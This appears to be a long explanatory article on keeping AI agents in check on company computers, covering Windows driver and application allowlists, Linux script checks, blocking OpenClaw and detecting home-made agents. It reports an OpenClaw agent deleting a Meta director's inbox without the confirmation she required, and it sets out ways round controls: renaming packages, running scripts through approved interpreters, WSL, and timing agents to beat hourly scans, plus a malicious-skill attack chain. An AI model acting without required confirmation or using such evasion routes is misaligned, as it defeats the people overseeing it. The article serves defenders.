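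Other owners cannot make an exception for a single driver and can only turn the whole policy off. To do that, they restart the PC, open the firmware menu and disable Secure Boot, then delete the policy's files from the part of the disk that the PC uses to start. After another restart, they can turn Secure Boot back on. This gets the scanner working again, but it also allows every other cross-signed driver that Microsoft has not individually blocked.

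Malware cannot do this alone, even with administrator rights, because somebody has to change the setting in the firmware menu. Microsoft requires the manual steps for that reason. They protect well against software that acts in secret, but less well against software that can give the owner instructions. Mac malware makers already include instructions for overriding Gatekeeper in their installers.

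An AI agent could weaken this protection without bad intentions. If asked to get an old scanner working, it might find Microsoft's published instructions and recommend them to the owner. Following them would remove the protection against all old drivers just to allow one.

### Moving drivers out of the kernel

Of the drivers that Sophos found, at least the 100 with a WHCP signature would have passed the 2026 policy until Microsoft revoked them. Microsoft now plans to vet its partners more strictly and expand its automated analysis of drivers. It also wants to remove outdated and low-quality drivers from the Windows Update catalogue.

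Microsoft's more ambitious plan is to reduce the number of third-party drivers in the kernel. Some will move to user mode, where Windows can limit what they access. Microsoft will replace others with its own class drivers, each of which serves a category of device. For example, one class driver handles USB network adapters, so their manufacturers don't need to supply their own kernel drivers.

Moving drivers to user mode would help even when Microsoft signs a malicious driver by mistake, because a user-mode driver does not automatically have control of the whole system. Microsoft has been working on faster user-mode drivers for expansion cards and says Wi-Fi support is coming soon, but its announcement gives no date for moving other drivers. A device abandoned by its manufacturer will get a replacement driver only if one of Microsoft's class drivers supports it.

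## Application allowlists on Windows and Linux: where default deny stops

Microsoft decides which old drivers the Windows kernel accepts, but leaves most decisions about ordinary programs to whoever manages the computer. A company can make those decisions with App Control for Business, the application control system built into Windows. Its former name, Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC), still appears in some Microsoft documentation. An App Control policy covers only kernel code until the administrator turns on an option that extends it to ordinary programs and scripts. After that, an AI agent that comes as an ordinary executable can't start unless a rule allows it.

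### Writing the rules

Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* uses the example of a department with many servers. They run software from a few known suppliers, plus one unsigned application that the department wrote itself and rarely changes. The administrator builds the policy in five steps:

1. The administrator sets up a reference server and installs everything the other servers are known to run.
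2. A Microsoft tool scans that server and writes the rules. It identifies signed software by publisher and the unsigned application by its hash.
3. The administrator deploys the policy in audit mode, in which every program still runs but Windows logs each file that the policy would have blocked.
4. The administrator reads the log and adds rules for legitimate programs that the scan missed.
5. The administrator removes the audit option, and Windows starts blocking.

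The fourth step takes judgement, because the log also lists software that nobody approved. If an employee has already installed an AI agent, an administrator who allows everything in the log allows the agent too. A short audit can also miss programs that people seldom use, such as a tax program that the finance team opens only in January.

Besides hashes and publishers, a rule can allow programs by the folder they are in. Each time such a program runs, Windows checks that only administrators can change the folder's contents, since otherwise an employee could copy any program into it. Such a rule works well if employees lack administrator rights, but it offers little protection against an agent that has them.

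App Control can also allow programs without the administrator writing rules for them, if the company's own deployment tool (which Microsoft calls a managed installer) installed them or Microsoft's cloud service rates them as reputable. It checks these two conditions only if no explicit rule applies, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cybersecurity agency, accepts rules by hash, by protected folder, or by publisher and product name together. It rejects rules that rely on a file name or anything else that is easy to change, although App Control offers them. The server example also does not meet ASD's standard, because it trusts everything that each supplier signs. For meeting the Australian requirements, Microsoft recommends either hashes or narrower rules that name both the file and its publisher.

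### What one update does to each rule

Suppose a company uses version 5.1 of an accounting program. The publisher discovers a security flaw in it and releases version 5.2. A month later the same publisher releases an AI agent as a separate program, signed with the same certificate.

| Rule the company wrote for version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Flawed version 5.1 | The new AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Blocked until the administrator adds its hash | Runs until the administrator removes its hash | Blocked |
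| Publisher | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Publisher, file name and minimum version | Runs | Runs until the administrator raises the minimum to 5.2 | Blocked |
| Folder | Runs if it is installed in the same folder | Runs if someone with administrator rights puts it back | Runs if an administrator installs it in that folder |

The hash rule is the strictest, but it blocks security fixes along with every other unlisted file. Microsoft's *Understanding the file hash rule condition in AppLocker*, which covers App Control's predecessor, warns that administrators must update hash rules by hand each time a file changes. Microsoft's scanning tool records four hashes for each file, so an update that replaces 50 files requires 200 new entries, or 400 if the tool can't tell whether the files run in the kernel.

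The publisher rule allows both version 5.2 and the agent without further approval, as a team identifier rule does on a Mac. For signed programs, the rule with a file name and minimum version is the best compromise because it allows updates, blocks the agent, and requires the administrator to act only to retire an old version.

A managed installer also reduces the work of updating the allowlist, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control* notes. When the IT department sends out a new version of a program with its deployment tool, App Control automatically allows the new files. The department has to be careful about what it puts into the tool, because App Control doesn't check those files separately.

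### Smart App Control for consumers

Home users are unlikely to write policies, so Windows 11 has a ready-made one called Smart App Control. It allows code with a valid signature from a publicly trusted certification authority. If a file is unsigned, Windows checks its reputation with Microsoft's cloud service and blocks it unless it is known to be trustworthy. text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026), a post on a Microsoft employee's personal blog, explains that the check covers libraries as well as the main program. A signed installer therefore can't get an unknown unsigned program past the check.

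ASD does not count cloud reputation checks as application control, and Smart App Control is much more permissive than a company allowlist. It would normally allow an unknown start-up's signed agent, but would block a hobbyist's unsigned agent until Microsoft's service rated it safe. While the feature is on, Microsoft's antivirus program also monitors most running programs less closely. That saves work on harmless software, but malware with a fraudulent signature is less likely to be caught.

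Smart App Control starts in evaluation mode, in which Windows observes how the owner uses the PC and turns the protection on if it seems suitable. It suits most consumers, but programmers and companies use too much unsigned or uncommon code for it to work smoothly.

Owners can turn Smart App Control off in the Windows Security app. Until April 2026, they could not turn it back on without resetting or reinstalling Windows. Microsoft removed that restriction in Windows 11 version 25H2, but Geek Rewind's *How to turn on or off Smart App Control in Windows 11* reports that the switch stayed greyed out on some PCs and that Microsoft released a fix on October 27, 2026.

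Owners can turn Smart App Control off and on again, which makes it easier to try, but they can't exempt a single program. If an owner turns it off to install an unsigned agent and then turns it back on, Windows checks the agent's files the next time they load and blocks them. To keep using the agent, the owner has to leave Smart App Control off for the whole PC.

### Why an allowlist cannot see a script

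Suppose an administrator has allowed Python because the finance team uses it to prepare reports. An employee downloads an AI agent, a text file called agent.py, and starts it with the command `python agent.py`. Windows finds Python on the allowlist and lets it run. Python then opens agent.py and carries out the instructions in it, but Windows detects only an approved program reading a file.

Only that file distinguishes the agent from a finance report. The agent's author could rewrite every line of it without changing Python's hash or signature, so a stricter rule for Python would not help. The same is true of Node.js, which runs programs written in JavaScript, including the agent OpenClaw. Some instructions are never saved to a file, because an interpreter also accepts code typed at a prompt or included in the command that starts it. A coding agent can test a few lines of its own code this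 way.

The simplest answer is to block the interpreter. *Execution Prevention*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack methods and defences, recommends this for Python wherever it isn't required. Receptionists can do without Python, but programmers and data analysts need interpreters, and they are also among the people most likely to want an agent.

### Script enforcement on Windows

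Microsoft's remedy is to have the interpreter query App Control before it runs a script. *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* calls such an interpreter "enlightened". App Control returns a result based on the organization's policy, but the interpreter has to enforce that result, and even Microsoft's own interpreters do so differently.

Windows Script Host, which runs an older kind of script, refuses any script that the policy does not allow. PowerShell, Microsoft's main tool for automating Windows, still runs such a script, but in Constrained Language Mode, which withholds many of the language's more powerful functions. The event log records the script as "blocked", so an administrator could wrongly conclude that it never ran. PowerShell also restricts typed commands even while the policy is only in audit mode, so some people's work may change before the company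 has decided to enforce the policy.

App Control does not control batch files directly, but it does check every program they start. Many third-party Python and Java interpreters run scripts without checking them against the App Control policy, so an administrator who allows one of these interpreters effectively allows every script it can run. Under such a policy, an agent written in PowerShell would lose some of its functions but could keep them all if it were rewritten in Python.

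Smart App Control has a similar gap. It blocks 40 types of downloaded files, including PowerShell and JavaScript files but not Python's .py files, when someone opens them from the Windows desktop. The block applies only when Windows itself opens the file, so it doesn't stop an interpreter that is already running from reading a script.

### The execution check on Linux

Linux administrators can build an allowlist with fapolicyd, a service that ASD recommends. Its rules can identify files by path, hash or type, or can allow whatever the package manager installed, an approach similar to Microsoft's managed installer. A rule based on file type can cover scripts as well as compiled programs, but not code that someone types at a prompt, because there is no file to check.

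When a user enters `./script.sh`, the Linux kernel checks whether the file may be executed, but when the user enters `sh script.sh`, it checks only the interpreter, `sh`, which then reads the script as data. In January 2025 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, accepted a change by Mickaël Salaün that lets interpreters check with the kernel whether a script may be executed, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/userspace-api/check_exec.rst*. The change, called AT_EXECVE_CHECK, arrived in Linux 6.14.

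The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes how an interpreter should use it:

1. The interpreter opens the script and passes the open file to the kernel with the new flag. Passing the file's name instead would give an attacker a chance to swap the file after the check.
2. The kernel performs the checks it would make before executing the file, but does not execute it. It returns zero if execution would be allowed.
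3. The interpreter reads two settings, called securebits, which determine whether it must obey the result and whether it may accept typed commands.

The two settings give an administrator four combinations.

| Enforce the check on files | Refuse typed commands | What the interpreter should do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Run everything, while the kernel can log the checks | Systems that are preparing for stricter rules |
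| Yes | No | Run only files that pass, but accept typed commands | Trusted users who might start a harmful script by accident |
| No | Yes | Run any script file, but refuse typed commands | Services whose script files another system already verifies |
| Yes | Yes | Run only files that pass and refuse typed commands | System services that need only trusted scripts |

With both settings on, a Python interpreter that enforces them would run agent.py only if the file passed the check, and would not run code included in the command. The settings would also stop a coding agent from testing code it had just written, so the strictest combination is a poor fit for a programmer's laptop.

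The check offers little protection on a system where users can approve their own files. On an ordinary Linux computer, a file's owner can mark it executable with one command, and so can an agent running under that person's account. The kernel documentation therefore says that only trusted code should be executable and that the system must protect that code from changes. AT_EXECVE_CHECK applies such a policy to scripts, but someone must still create the policy.

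### Why the interpreter has to cooperate

Windows and Linux both leave enforcement to the interpreter because only the interpreter can distinguish text it will run as instructions from text it will treat as data. Python might open one file to run it and another to count its words, but the kernel receives two identical requests to read a file. The Linux kernel's *exec*, the note that accompanied the change, points out that separating the check from enforcement also lets administrators log what would fail before their systems are ready to block it.

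An interpreter that doesn't check whether policy allows a script will run the script either way. Default deny can help, because an administrator can allow only interpreters that make this check and block all others, including copies that users bring in. But this works only if a version that makes the check exists. For interpreters that Microsoft did not write, it advises asking the vendor.

Even if every script interpreter cooperated with the allowlist, an agent's plain-language instructions would go unchecked. An approved, compiled agent can follow the instructions in a skill file using its own built-in tools, without starting Python or PowerShell. Its maker could have it submit skill files to the kernel for checking, but that would not cover the web pages and emails the agent reads during a task.

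### Approved programs that load other code

Windows comes with signed programs made to build, load or start other code. A policy that trusts everything Microsoft signs allows them all. An attacker who can't run their own program may be able to use one of these to run harmful code instead, a tactic that security specialists call "living off the land".

Microsoft publishes a list of programs that can be used to bypass App Control and advises companies to block those they don't need. The list includes PowerShell and a tool for building software. For some programs, only old versions are dangerous. Microsoft says the latest release of BGInfo, a small utility, fixes the problem. A company can add the list to its policy and still trust Microsoft's signature in general, because App Control applies deny rules first.

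Like any denylist, this one covers only programs already known to be open to misuse. Companies also have to leave the programs they use off the list. A programmer and their coding agent may both need the build tool every day. Default deny therefore gives the least protection on the computers where people have the most reason to run agents.

Application control also can't help much when an attacker exploits a flaw in an approved program already running, because the harmful code then runs inside that program. ASD therefore tells organisations to keep their antivirus software and treat application control as one of several layers.

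### Evidence on effect and cost

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gives application control its highest rating, "essential", in *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*. In the same publication, it predicts medium resistance from users, high initial costs and medium maintenance costs. ASD also wants organisations to review their rules at least once a year. In the United States, NIST has a guide to application control, SP 800-167. These are expert recommendations, and few measurements support them.

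The best-known figure comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012). It found that at least 85% of the intrusions the agency responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that four measures together would have mitigated: allowlisting, updating applications, updating operating systems and limiting administrator rights. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of allowlisting, and it is a judgement about what would have happened, not a comparison of protected and unprotected networks. It is also 15 years old and predates AI agents.

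The Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) surveyed government bodies, 94% of which took part. The share that met the second of three levels for application control fell from 57% in 2022–23 to 36% in 2023–24, then rose to 48% in 2024–25.

The fall reflects a stricter test that ASD introduced in November 2023. Attackers were more often using legitimate programs already on the system, so ASD began to require the use of Microsoft's list of misusable programs at the second level, not just the third. Many government departments and agencies have had to reach the second level since July 2022, so the survey does show that application control is hard to put in place even when it is mandatory. In 2025, 59% of the bodies said that old technology had hindered their work on ASD's eight main security measures, which include application control.

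Evidence on staff time is weaker still. Staff have to read logs of blocked programs, help employees whose software won't start, and add or update rules. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact*, a study commissioned by the allowlisting company Airlock Digital, modelled a business with 20,000 computers. It estimated 40 hours of an analyst's time for the initial deployment and 2.5 hours a week after that. That is 130 hours a year, or about 23 seconds per computer.

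That is hard to reconcile with ASD's "medium" maintenance cost, unless the business uses very standard software or its employees rarely ask for anything new. The estimate covers one analyst but not the time employees lose waiting for approval. Airlock Digital also advertises that the study found a reduction in breach risk of more than 25%, and that none of the customers interviewed had reported a breach since deployment. The risk reduction is another output of the model. The claim about customers has no comparison group, and a company that had suffered a breach might well have declined the interview.

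*Cyber Defense as a Complex Adaptive System* (2017) models allowlisting in a hypothetical government agency whose many computers need different and changing software. An agency can use a model like this to compare policies, but not to count the intrusions that a policy has stopped.

There is no good public measurement of how many intrusions application control prevents by itself, or of how much staff time handling exceptions takes. Australia is well placed to produce the first, because ASD knows which government bodies have reached each level and responded to 408 incidents that such bodies reported in 2024–25. It could compare incident rates between levels, but it would have to correct for uneven reporting, because only 35% of the bodies said they told ASD about at least half of their incidents. Bodies that run application control well may also notice and report a larger share of attacks,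 which would make them look less secure than they are.

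## OpenClaw on company computers: blocking an agent that runs inside approved software

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that runs on the user's computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was briefly known as Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Its popularity surged in January 2026. Steinberger joined OpenAI the following month, and OpenAI promised to keep OpenClaw open source and support it through a foundation, according to an Ars Technica report excerpted by SoylentNews.

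A user sends OpenClaw a request through a chat app or schedules a job, and the agent carries it out using services such as Slack, Outlook and Google Workspace. Its central component, the Gateway, manages these connections and holds their credentials. In the package version that programmers install, the Gateway runs in Node.js. It starts as a background service under the user's account, or from the user's Startup folder if Windows blocks the creation of the service. The agent therefore has the user's rights, while an application allowlist detects only Node.js, an approved interpreter, reading a file.

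According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, and send messages to anyone if it has access to a channel. By default it runs commands on the host computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* adds that sandboxing, which would confine those commands, is off unless someone configures it. The project considers this the right design for a personal assistant with one trusted user.

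OpenClaw's *Security* also describes the software's defaults as "conservative", because the Gateway normally accepts connections only from the same computer and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code. These defaults limit who can give the agent orders, but do little to restrict its actions after it reads a malicious email for its user.

### Why companies want it off their machines

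In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft advised treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary workstations. Their concern is that the agent takes in code from strangers, in the form of skills, and text from strangers, in the form of messages and web pages, and acts on both with valid credentials. They describe a plausible attack:

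1. An attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry.
2. A developer installs it, or the agent does so itself because the skill looks useful for a task.
3. The skill gets access to the agent's stored tokens and saved instructions.
4. The attacker uses the tokens through ordinary interfaces, where the activity resembles legitimate automation.
5. A changed schedule or a permanent permission keeps the access open.

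The attack can work without adding a new executable to the computer, so there may be nothing for a signature check to block. Microsoft recommends that anyone evaluating OpenClaw use a separate computer or virtual machine with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data, and expect to rebuild that machine regularly.

Some companies had already barred OpenClaw from their computers. Jason Grad, who runs the web proxy company Massive, told his 20 employees on January 26 to keep the agent off company hardware, before any of them had installed it. Meta banned it from work machines, according to Futurism's *China Alarmed by Spread of OpenClaw Agents*. Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox without doing so.

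In March, China's government warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls this a ban, but a Reuters source quoted by Futurism said their agency had only discouraged staff from installing it. Meanwhile, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan for OpenClaw developers. Grad's company was similarly ambivalent, releasing a product for OpenClaw agents within weeks of his warning. With this much enthusiasm for OpenClaw, a company needs more than a written policy to enforce a ban on it.

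### Cutting Node.js off from the network

Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, includes a ready-made group of settings against OpenClaw called the *Local AI Agent Baseline*, which is still in preview. The baseline restricts the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows PC, and adds two firewall rules, instead of detecting OpenClaw itself. Each rule blocks outgoing TCP connections, which web traffic normally uses, from a program called node.exe in one particular folder. OpenClaw can still start under these rules, but it can't reach a model on the internet or the user's online accounts.

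Microsoft warns that the settings may not block every way of running an agent and may block other software. A firewall rule tied to one folder has no effect on a copy of Node.js in another. The rules also apply to everything the listed copies of Node.js run, so OpenClaw loses its connection, but so do programmers' tools such as npm, the usual program for downloading JavaScript packages. The baseline therefore suits an accounts department much better than a software team.

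OpenClaw has also changed how it installs on Windows. In July 2026, the OpenClaw desktop app's standard local setup placed the Gateway inside WSL, so restricting WSL was a sensible measure. By late November, OpenClaw's *Windows* recommended a Gateway package from the Microsoft Store, which runs directly on Windows in an isolated session. A backup desktop app doesn't need Node.js on the PC. It includes its own copy of Bun, an alternative to Node.js that the firewall rules don't mention.

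Microsoft is therefore helping companies block OpenClaw while distributing part of it through its own store. The two policies are compatible, because an isolated Gateway is less dangerous than one with the user's full rights. In June, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenClaw runs natively on Windows and, in the same post, introduced Execution Containers, its system for limiting what an agent can access. But an administrator who applied the baseline to block OpenClaw entirely now has to check whether it still does.

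### Matching names on the Mac

On Macs, a company can block programs with Santa, a tool from North Pole Security. The vendor's *Blocking OpenClaw* sets out several layers of rules that differ in what they rely on.

The easiest part of OpenClaw to block is its companion app for the Mac, because its developer signs it. The app has had three internal names, one for each name of the project. An administrator can write a rule for each, but a single rule on the developer's team identifier in the signature covers all three and any name the same developer adopts later.

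The package version has no such signature of its own. Users install it with a script from OpenClaw's website, or through npm or Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software. North Pole's rules therefore examine the text of the command that starts an approved program:

- Santa blocks curl, Apple's command-line download tool, if the command contains one of the project's three web addresses.
- It blocks the bash shell if the command runs Homebrew and contains one of the project's three names.
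- It blocks Node.js if the command uses npm with one of those names, or starts an installed copy of the package under one of them.

All other uses of curl, bash and Node.js continue as before. Programmers can therefore keep a working copy of Node.js, which is an advantage over the Windows baseline. The Node.js rule identifies the interpreter by its signature, but the copy that Homebrew installs has no publisher's signature. A company whose programmers use that copy needs another type of rule, which North Pole's commercial product, Workshop, can generate for every Homebrew version of Node.js.

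North Pole says its name-based rules are "not airtight", because a motivated user can rename the package or its folder. An employee could copy OpenClaw into a folder called "notes" and start it from there with a command that contains none of the forbidden words. The rules can also produce false positives. A security analyst who downloads OpenClaw's installation script to study it would trigger the rule for curl.

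Microsoft's security researchers use the same kind of text search to find OpenClaw on company computers. One of their queries searches 30 days of records for commands or file names containing any of the project's three names. It would also miss the renamed copy, and it could list an employee who had only opened a document called "openclaw policy.docx". An analyst can rule out a false match like that in a minute, but a missed copy is more serious because nobody knows to look for it.

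North Pole expects its rules to stop most cases, which seems reasonable for employees who install the agent without thinking much about company policy. It recommends a message that explains the block, so people ask for permission instead of looking for a way around it.

### Withholding company data instead of blocking the agent

Intune gained another option in November 2026, which leaves the agent running but takes away the device's access to company data. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* describes this software compliance policy, which is in public preview. It works as follows:

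1. Intune collects a list of the apps installed on each managed Windows PC.
2. The administrator finds the unwanted app in the list and copies its identifier into the policy.
3. If Intune finds that app on a PC, it marks the whole PC as non-compliant.
4. The company's access rules then refuse that PC's requests for protected data, even while the agent is not running.
5. After uninstalling the app, the employee can ask for a new check and get access back.

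This puts strong pressure on an employee who needs company email for work. It also avoids the technical problem of stopping a program that runs inside another one. But the employee can still use the agent, which can read company files already on the laptop.

The policy targets installed apps rather than agents. In the preview, administrators cannot select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone executables, which are three of the most common ways to install an agent. If an unwanted agent is an extension, administrators could restrict the editor it runs in, but this would also affect everyone who uses the editor for ordinary work. Some agents work with several host apps and may need a policy entry for each.

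The identifier for a Store app is its full package name, and for other Windows apps it is a product code from MSI, Microsoft's installer format. Either can change when the publisher releases a new version, so an administrator should check after an update that the entry still matches.

The table compares Microsoft's two measures for four ways of running OpenClaw on Windows. Microsoft has not published such a comparison, and the results follow from how each measure identifies software.

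| How OpenClaw runs | Intune's OpenClaw baseline | Software compliance policy |
|---|---|---|
| npm package, with Node.js in one of the two listed folders | Loses its network connection | Cannot be selected |
| npm package, with Node.js in any other folder | Keeps its connection | Cannot be selected |
| Backup desktop app with its own copy of Bun | Keeps its connection | Probably cannot be selected, because its installer is not in the MSI format |
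| Gateway package from the Microsoft Store | Probably keeps its connection, because Store apps have their own folder | Can be selected if it appears in Intune's list |

The compliance policy works best on the Store version, which runs in isolation and is probably the safest of the four. An employee can avoid the policy by switching to the npm package, which by default runs with all of the employee's rights. A company that relies only on this policy could end up with fewer visible copies of OpenClaw but a larger share of dangerous ones.

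### Agents that are not products

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) sorts the agents on company computers into nine classes and finds that many agents, unlike OpenClaw, have no name to search for. The table lists each class with an example and shows how far the software's own identity, including its file name, folder and signer, reveals it.

| Class | Example | Does the software's identity reveal it? |
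|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Yes |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Yes |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Yes |
| Agents inside ordinary code editors | GitHub Copilot | Sometimes |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | Yes |
| Browsers with a built-in agent | Perplexity Comet | Yes |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | No |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model and runs commands | No |
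| Supporting software | MCP servers | Sometimes |

The classes overlap, since Claude Code can run as an extension inside an editor and start its own MCP servers. Products and home-made agents still differ clearly in the traces they leave. On one laptop, Claude Code left six kinds of traces, including its program file, an editor extension, settings folders and a history of past projects. A short Python script that imitated an agent's activity left two, a connection to a model and a command shell, and both disappeared when the script stopped.

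Canale and Soulis worry about home-made agents because agents make it easy to build more tools. In their simple model of how unapproved software accumulates, the company removes a share δ of the unapproved tools on its computers each month. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each agent creates σ new tools a month. If σφ is larger than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially, even if employees add none themselves.

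If σφ is 10% a month and a company removes 5% of the tools each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month and doubles within a little over 14 months. If the company removes 15%, the total levels off. In the paper's illustration, that happens at ten tools per employee, ten times as many as without agents. The mathematics is sound, but Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, and they don't claim that any company is above the threshold today. The model is a good reason to measure how many tools agents leave behind, but it isn't yet a reason to expect runaway growth.

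### The behavioural twin

If a home-made agent has no identity of its own, a company might try to recognise it by its behaviour. Security software often catches unknown malware this way. An agent also has a typical pattern of keeping a connection to a remote service and running commands between messages.

Canale and Soulis argue that this pattern can't be enough, because every agent has a "behavioural twin". For example, an agent might be a Python script that asks a model for instructions every five seconds and passes commands to a shell. Replacing the model's address with that of a public software package index turns it into an ordinary automation script that starts the same programs and makes connections at the same times.

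They formalize the argument by describing each running program *p* with two sets of facts. Its behaviour, β(*p*), includes the programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. Its identity, ι(*p*), includes the software's name and the name of the service it contacts. If an agent *a* and an ordinary script *b* have the same β, any detector *f* that uses only β must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), so it either misses the agent or wrongly flags the script.

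The argument is valid, but it applies only to an agent that is an exact twin of real automation. A real agent may differ in ways that a better detector could measure. For instance, models stream their answers in small pieces, and an agent tends to run a command just after an answer ends. Canale and Soulis accept this and leave such detectors to future work.

Their own program, Agent Detector, identifies agents by both their behaviour and the remote service they connect to. It is open source and runs on Windows, with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 addresses or address ranges of AI services. Its main rule for home-made agents flags a process that is connected to a known model service and has also started a shell or another interpreter. The rule does not flag the twin, because the twin is not connected to a known model service.

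Microsoft's security software, Defender, also looks for agents on company PCs, but only for named products, which include OpenClaw. Agent Detector's catalogue did not include OpenClaw when Canale and Soulis tested the tool, so only the general rules could have found OpenClaw.

### A bench of 24 programs

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that are not agents by themselves, and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads behaved like agents in the test. Five were routine programming jobs, such as downloading packages, and the last was a script with a setting that had caused an earlier version of the detector to give a wrong result.

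The synthetic agents were written in Python, Node.js and PowerShell. Most of them contacted a real model service every few seconds and sent a harmless command to a shell. Their requests used an invalid key, so the service refused each one and no model ever replied. The bench started each program, waited eight seconds and monitored it for 24 seconds. The series ran five times with ordinary user rights and five times with administrator rights.

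Three simpler detectors monitored the same programs for comparison. The table gives the results with ordinary rights, counting a program as flagged if the detector caught it in most of the five runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Components found, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known names | A program file name from the catalogue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
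| Narrow behaviour rule | An interpreter with a web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behaviour rule | Any program with a web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | Behaviour combined with the identity of the service | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary npm installation. On the laptop, the broad rule also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop. A company that acted on these alerts would repeatedly interrupt its programmers.

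Canale and Soulis call the first detector a signature detector, but it compares file names and does not check cryptographic signatures. It was certain to score zero on the 12 test agents, because they were all home-made and ran in general-purpose interpreters. It did find the real AI products installed on the laptop. A cryptographic check would also have missed the test agents, since it would have confirmed that Python and Node.js were genuine.

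Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as the paper says. Canale and Soulis corrected the program twice after seeing its mistakes on this test bench, so five of the test cases were no longer new. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. With administrator rights, it missed one of those two in every run. It also always scanned within seconds of an agent starting, but in normal use it scans once an hour.

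### What an hourly scan misses

With administrator rights, Agent Detector missed one agent, which called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. In a separate test, Canale and Soulis scanned this agent 40 times at random moments while it worked, and Agent Detector found it 15 times.

Repeated scans can make up for the low detection rate if the agent works all day. If each hourly scan has an independent 15-in-40 chance of detecting the agent while it works, eight scans would detect it at least once about 98% of the time. An agent that works for only half an hour a day would go undetected on most days.

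The agent was also easy to detect in one respect, because it used Anthropic's service, which has its own published range of internet addresses. Agent Detector could therefore identify the service from the connection's address alone. Many other model services share addresses with unrelated websites. To identify those, Agent Detector relies on Windows' temporary record of recently used site names, where each entry lasts at most one to five minutes. Once the entry expires, Agent Detector can no longer identify the service behind an open connection, so an hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open for an hour.

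Three more test cases went completely undetected. One agent reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside WSL. The WSL result supports Microsoft's decision to restrict WSL in its OpenClaw baseline, because Windows' lists of programs and connections don't cover what runs there.

The tests all ran on one laptop, with agents that Canale and Soulis had built. They can show which kinds of evidence fail on which kinds of agent, but not how many unapproved agents a company has or how often Agent Detector would raise a false alarm across thousands of computers. Canale and Soulis propose a trial on employees' PCs, which would measure both.

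### Informing, blocking and the limits of a signature

Agent Detector never blocks anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it displays a notice that the user must acknowledge, and it repeats the notice after every scan that still finds the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know the rules, and that blocking pushes them towards personal devices, which the company cannot monitor. This is a good argument about employees but a weaker one about agents, because a malicious skill can copy a laptop's credentials before its owner has read the notice.

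The notice also reduces employees' privacy. Agent Detector does not read prompts or files, but a record of every hour in which an employee had an agent running forms a timeline of that person's work. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff would have to consult the works council before introducing Agent Detector. Canale and Soulis also concede that a user with administrator rights can hide an agent.

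Signature rules can't fill this gap, because a home-made agent has no publisher to block. A publisher rule can block OpenClaw's Mac app even if its developer renames it, but it can't single out 40 lines of Python that an analyst writes to get instructions from a model and carry them out. Blocking the script by its hash wouldn't work either, because no denylist would contain the hash, and it changes whenever the analyst or the agent edits a line.

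A company that needs very little software can block agents without having to recognise them. The anonymous chief executive of a major software company told Ars Technica that the company allows only about 15 programs on its devices and expects everything else to be blocked automatically. This rule can stop both OpenClaw and the analyst's script if none of the 15 programs can run them.

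## Signing and containing approved agents on Windows

A company that wants its employees to use AI agents has to decide what an approved agent may do. Microsoft's approach for Windows combines signatures, which identify an agent's publisher, with limits on what the agent can access. Microsoft described this approach in October 2025, when it announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that operates a PC's apps by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would.

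### Four principles for agents in Windows

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) sets four principles for agents that use Windows' new agent features:

- **Separate accounts.** The agent runs under its own account, so Windows can apply different rules to it and distinguish its actions from the user's.
- **Limited privileges.** The agent starts with few permissions and gets access only to what the user grants, which the user can withdraw at any time.
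- **Trusted signatures.** A trusted source must have signed the agent, which makes it possible to revoke and block one that behaves badly.
- **Privacy.** Windows should help agents collect and process data only for clearly defined purposes.

The signing principle applies only to "agents that integrate with Windows", and a Python script that calls a model and runs commands can do a great deal without integrating. The statement also does not define a trusted source. If any publisher with a publicly trusted certificate qualifies, the criminals who bought fraudulent signatures from Fox Tempest would qualify too.

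Revocation is the more valuable part of the principle. If Windows checks signatures whenever an agent starts, one revocation can block every copy of a harmful agent, including renamed ones. Revocation works even if the fault is in a model on the publisher's servers, because the program that connects to the model no longer runs.

### What Windows enforces so far

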